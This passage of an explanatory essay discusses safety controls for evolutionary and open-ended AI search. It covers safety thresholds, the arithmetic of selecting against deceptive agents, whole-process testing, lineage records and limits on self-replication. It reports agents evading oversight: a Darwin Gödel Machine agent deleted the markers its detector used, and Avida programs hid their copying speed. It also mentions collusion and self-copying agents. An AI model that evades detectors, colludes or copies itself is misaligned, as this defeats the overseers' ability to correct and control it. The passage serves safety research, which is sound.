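Selection can also favor agents that game a fixed score without changing it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the test tasks doesn't stop agents from gaming the training tasks. They recommend varied tests that researchers replace from time to time. Replacing tests makes scores from before and after the change harder to compare.

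Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how far a new candidate can depart from behaviour that people already consider safe. In the earlier maze example, a limit of 3 would have rejected the robot in the unexplored corridor, whose novelty was 5, and kept the one in the dead end. If the program measures from the most recently accepted behaviour, ten steps of length 1 can all pass and still take the search a distance of 10 from its start. Measuring every candidate from the original safe behaviours prevents this drift, but the search will eventually run out of new behaviours to find.

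They also propose a budget for complexity, so that artifacts don't become too complicated for people to evaluate. If complexity is the length of an artifact's shortest description, a fixed budget allows only a finite number of artifacts, so the search eventually stops being open-ended. People could raise the budget as they learn, but the search could then go no faster than human understanding.

A further difficulty with any limit of this kind is that a program may find out that a candidate is dangerous only by running it. Ecoffet and colleagues propose benchmarks that would measure how many extra candidates a search needs if it has to avoid doing this. In one, a MAP-Elites search has to find excellent solutions in certain cells without ever finding a good one in a set of forbidden cells. In a simpler one, novelty search has to discover as many behaviours as possible without ever testing a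 robot that hits a wall.

### Selecting for safety as well as performance

A developer can also include safety in the fitness score. The simplest way is to add a safety score to the performance score, but then an agent can make up for poor safety with good performance. If agent A scores 60 for performance and 90 for safety, and agent B scores 85 and 70, B wins 155 to 150. A minimum safety score of 80 would exclude B.

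The minimum also has a drawback, because removing B may discard a useful tool that a later, safer version could have inherited. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept weak agents in its archive for this reason, but keeping unsafe agents is harder to justify if they can do harm while archived.

Safety tests also miss some deceptive agents. In the earlier example explaining Harris's model, capability added 3 to an agent's fitness and deception added 2. Suppose evaluators catch a share p of the deceivers and give them no descendants. Deceivers then average 5 × (1 − p), which is less than an honest agent's 3 only if the evaluators catch more than 40% of them. If the test also wrongly excludes 10% of honest agents, the honest average falls to 2.7, and the evaluators must catch more than 46% of deceivers.

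Even a test that meets this standard can stop working. If it catches a new kind of deceiver only 20% of the time, that deceiver averages 4 and spreads. Real tests have stopped working as agents evolved. Programs in Avida evolved to hide their copying speed, and in a Darwin Gödel Machine run aimed at reducing false reports, one agent removed the markers the detector relied on. Harris's objective criteria wouldn't have prevented either case, since both tests were already automatic.

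Ecoffet and colleagues say that relying on people to guide a search can make it too expensive to run, and they suggest training a model of human preferences to do some of the work. Sheth and colleagues propose an overseer that evolves along with the system it judges. This could keep the tests from going out of date, but a changing overseer is itself hard to certify. The overseer and the system could also end up in the kind of arms race seen in hide-and-seek, with no guarantee that the overseer would stay ahead.

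### Testing the whole process

Safety tests usually examine one finished model. Sheth and colleagues argue that an evolving system needs tests of the entire process, because its goals may change after the test and because individually harmless agents can cause harm together. Agents with no goal of causing harm may still each have to harm others to keep up. In Han and colleagues' experiment, whether collusion spread depended on how many agents had to collude before they benefited, which a test of one agent would have missed.

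Ecoffet and colleagues suggest checking how predictable a search is by running it for a while, copying its state, and continuing each copy with different random numbers. A test of one copy is informative about the others if they end up much alike, but not if they diverge.

This kind of testing becomes expensive when the failure is rare. If 20 independent runs all end safely, the chance of a catastrophe in each run could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Getting that figure down to 1% takes 299 safe runs:

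0.99^299 ≈ 0.05

One run of POET, which uses a single simple walker design, took about ten days on 256 processor cores. On the same hardware, 299 runs would take more than eight years. The result would apply only to the conditions tested, so a new language model or set of tools would require more runs. Ecoffet and colleagues want researchers to start with representative, low-stakes systems to study control before failures become critical.

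Evolutionary search can also help with testing. Researchers already use MAP-Elites to find varied prompts that make language models misbehave, so that developers can train the models to resist them.

Sheth and colleagues also describe two arguments against adopting many of these safeguards now. Some people think that today's open-ended systems are too weak to cause great harm and that heavy safeguards would hold back the field. This argument is stronger for an experiment with simulated walkers than for agents that write and run code. Others think such systems are impossible to control, so safeguards are futile. The tame foxes are evidence against this view, at least while people decide which individuals reproduce.

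### Controls on reproduction

Even if people can't predict what will evolve, they can try to control what gets copied. According to Rana and Singh, Müller and colleagues want regulators to control replication and heredity and to reshape selection. They would also treat fine-tuned models, merged models and adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model) as genetic material.

Rana and Singh turn this into requirements for developers of high-impact agents. Developers would have to keep lineage records that cover prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings. Before release, they would have to meet several conditions:

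- The agent can't obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision.
- Each variant carries a digital signature that its issuer can revoke.
- The agent runs in an isolated environment, and an independent system logs its high-risk actions.
- It passes shutdown tests, set in advance, under conditions unlike those of its training.

Rana and Singh's letter contains no data, but earlier experiments support parts of it. Researchers could trace every change through a Darwin Gödel Machine agent's ancestry, which allowed them to notice that it had removed its markers. Including memories in the records also makes sense, because Shao and colleagues' coding agent became much more willing to write harmful code as a result of its own notes, and a record of its weights alone would have shown no change.

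The time that controls require depends on when they apply. If a person spent ten minutes approving every new variant, the 80 rounds of a Darwin Gödel Machine run would require about 13 hours of work. A search that tried a million programs, as FunSearch did, would require 19 years of nonstop work. Checking only the variants that leave the laboratory would take far less time, but only the other safeguards would then cover the search itself.

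Imperfect controls on copying can still stop a population from growing. In the earlier example of self-copying agents, each copy left 1.25 successors on average. Blocking just over a fifth of those successors would bring the average below one, and the population would shrink. But if an inherited change let the controls block only a tenth of a variant's successors, the variant would still average 1.125 successors per copy, and its population would keep growing. This is a reason to have the controls in place, as Müller and colleagues want, before agents can both copy themselves and vary.

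Selection among developers could also weaken these safeguards. If records and signatures slow a company down, competitors that skip them may gain customers, which is the pressure Hendrycks describes. Rules that apply to every company would reduce this problem, but they would do less about open-weight models, because anyone who already has the weights can modify them without keeping a record.

### Deciding which systems need controls

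Applying all these rules to every chatbot would be wasteful. The precautionary principle that Müller and colleagues invoke calls for cost-effective measures, so regulators need a way to pick out the systems that could evolve. Rana and Singh propose an assessment of five properties. Here is how the Hyperagents experiments might come out:

| Property | Hyperagents |
|---|---|
| Creates new copies or instances by itself | only inside the researchers' program |
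| Passes on prompts, memories, tools or code | yes |
| Changes what it passes on | yes, by rewriting its code |
| Faces selection | yes, through benchmark scores |
| Has access to the outside world | very little, from inside a container |

The system already has inherited variation and selection, so the researchers' control over it depends mainly on the properties in the first and last rows. Many of Rana and Singh's release conditions concern the same two properties. Assessing only the language model's capability would miss this.

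Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but their conditions are mostly prohibitions and required precautions, without numbers. One possible measure is the average number of working successors an agent leaves without human help. Above one, the population could grow by itself. Testers could estimate this number in an isolated network, but the result would depend on how well that network's defences matched those of real ones, and a new variant could exceed the estimate.

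Developers might also divide a system into parts that each stay below the threshold. One service could store an agent's memories, another could rewrite its tools, and a third could start new copies. Rana and Singh partly address this by proposing to assess whether the whole system around a model contains a working evolutionary loop. The assessor would still need access to all the parts, which is harder to arrange when different companies run them.
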